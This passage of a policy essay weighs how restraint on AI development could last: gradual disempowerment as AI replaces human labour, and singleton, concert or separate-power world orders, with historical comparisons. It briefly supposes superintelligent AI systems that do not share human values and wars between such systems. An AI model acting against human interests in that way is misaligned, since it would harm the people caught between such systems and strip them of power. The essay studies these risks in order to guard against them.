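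Restraint would therefore have to survive pressure from within. Kulveit and colleagues propose human oversight of critical decisions, limits on what AI may own, and taxes on its earnings. They concede that the incentive to evade such rules grows with the value they sacrifice, and they expect the rules to work mainly as stopgaps. If only some countries adopted such rules, the strongest economies might be those whose people had the least power. They quote a 2024 paper by MacInnes and others on competition between states: "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people."

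The argument also suggests that Upland's villagers would defend the ban on engines, and they can protect it because the assembly needs their labour and taxes. If Upland first allowed machines to do most of the work, the assembly could later ignore villagers who wanted a different machine banned. A state that wants to remain able to restrain itself may therefore have to avoid replacing its citizens with machines before it faces a more dangerous decision.

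Kulveit and colleagues describe a chain of plausible mechanisms but don't estimate how fast they would work. Norway is an exception to the pattern of oil states. It was already a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it has remained one. A country with strong institutions might similarly keep its government responsive after AI has taken over most work, although the comparison is limited because Norwegians still do most of the jobs and pay a large share of the taxes. *Why do we need social singularity?* objects that such scenarios assume uninterrupted technological progress. An agreement on restraint would try to interrupt that progress, but one that halted development at today's level would still let existing systems spread through offices and armies.

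### One authority, a concert or separate powers

Three kinds of world order could make restraint last. A singleton could impose it. A concert, in which a few great powers settle important questions together, could agree on it. In the third kind, powers would have such strong defences and so little need for one another that each could restrain itself regardless of what the others did.

| Order | What it needs | How it fails | Tyranny | Stagnation |
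|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singleton | An authority that no rival can challenge from outside or inside | Bad rulers, or a break-up into rival states | Could be worldwide and permanent | Likely unless it protects variety |
| Concert | Powers that can check promises and respond in time | Secret breakout, an unrelated quarrel, or a new power that won't join | Members may oppress everyone else together | Possible in whatever they jointly ban |
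| Loosely coupled powers | Defence that stays much cheaper than attack | A new weapon, or an accident that reaches everyone | Local, but outsiders can't end it | Limited, because each can try something different |

A singleton deals best with a technology whose failure could kill everyone, because its ban applies to everyone. But a singleton's own failures are the hardest to repair. The economist Bryan Caplan, whom Assadi quotes, points out that people under a worldwide totalitarian state would have no freer country to compare it with or learn from. Its rulers could let science and the economy decline without falling behind anyone, and might prefer to, since an unchanging society is easier to control. Hanson's worry about a world without rival cultures applies even if the rulers mean well.

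Bostrom replies that a singleton could be a minimal authority that guarantees security and leaves different societies to live as they like. It could also deliberately preserve regional variety. He thinks a singleton of some kind is more likely than not to form eventually, because human organisation has grown from bands to states to international bodies. Assadi sees the same trend but notes that no state has ever ruled the whole world. Even a world state that lasted a million years before breaking up would have governed for only a tiny part of the time the Earth can still support life.

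The cooperation among Europe's great powers after Napoleon's defeat in 1815 is a partial test of a concert. They met to settle disputes and avoided war with one another until the Crimean War. But their cooperation also harmed others. Austria crushed a constitutional revolution in Naples in 1821 with Russian and Prussian support, and two years later France invaded Spain to restore its king's absolute power. A concert that banned dangerous AI could likewise use its inspectors and chips against people who threatened only its members' rule.

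A concert also becomes more fragile as it grows. If each member has a 2 percent chance a year of abandoning the agreement, and one departure ends it, a treaty among five powers has an even chance of collapsing within about 7 years, compared with about 17 years for a treaty between two. Milner and Solstad's finding that states adopt technology faster when power is dispersed is another reason to expect trouble in a larger concert. But a two-member concert would have to control everyone else, or persuade them with the kinds of penalties and payments that earlier coalitions have used.

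Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively prefer several powers to one. They imagine that every superintelligent AI has a 10 percent chance of sharing human values. A single system probably would not share them, but in a large population about a tenth of the systems would. These allies might protect people by joining coalitions, as small states do. The benefit depends on the systems turning out differently, and systems all built by the same method might share the same faults. A hundred of them would then be little safer than one. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that long wars between AI systems could kill the people caught between them.

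Loosely coupled powers avoid most of these bargaining problems, and a bad government in one need not harm the others. But each power can restrain only itself. Self-restraint is enough for a country that bans AI officials because it wants human ones, but it does not protect a country from an AI system that a neighbour builds and cannot control.

These orders also differ in how easily people could abandon them. The members of a concert could tighten their agreement into a singleton if they found they needed one, or let it lapse if the technology turned out to be safe. A singleton with AGI to watch its subjects and preserve its goals might never allow a concert to replace it. Governments therefore have a reason to try a concert first when they are unsure how dangerous a technology is, as long as they can detect a breakout early enough to respond.
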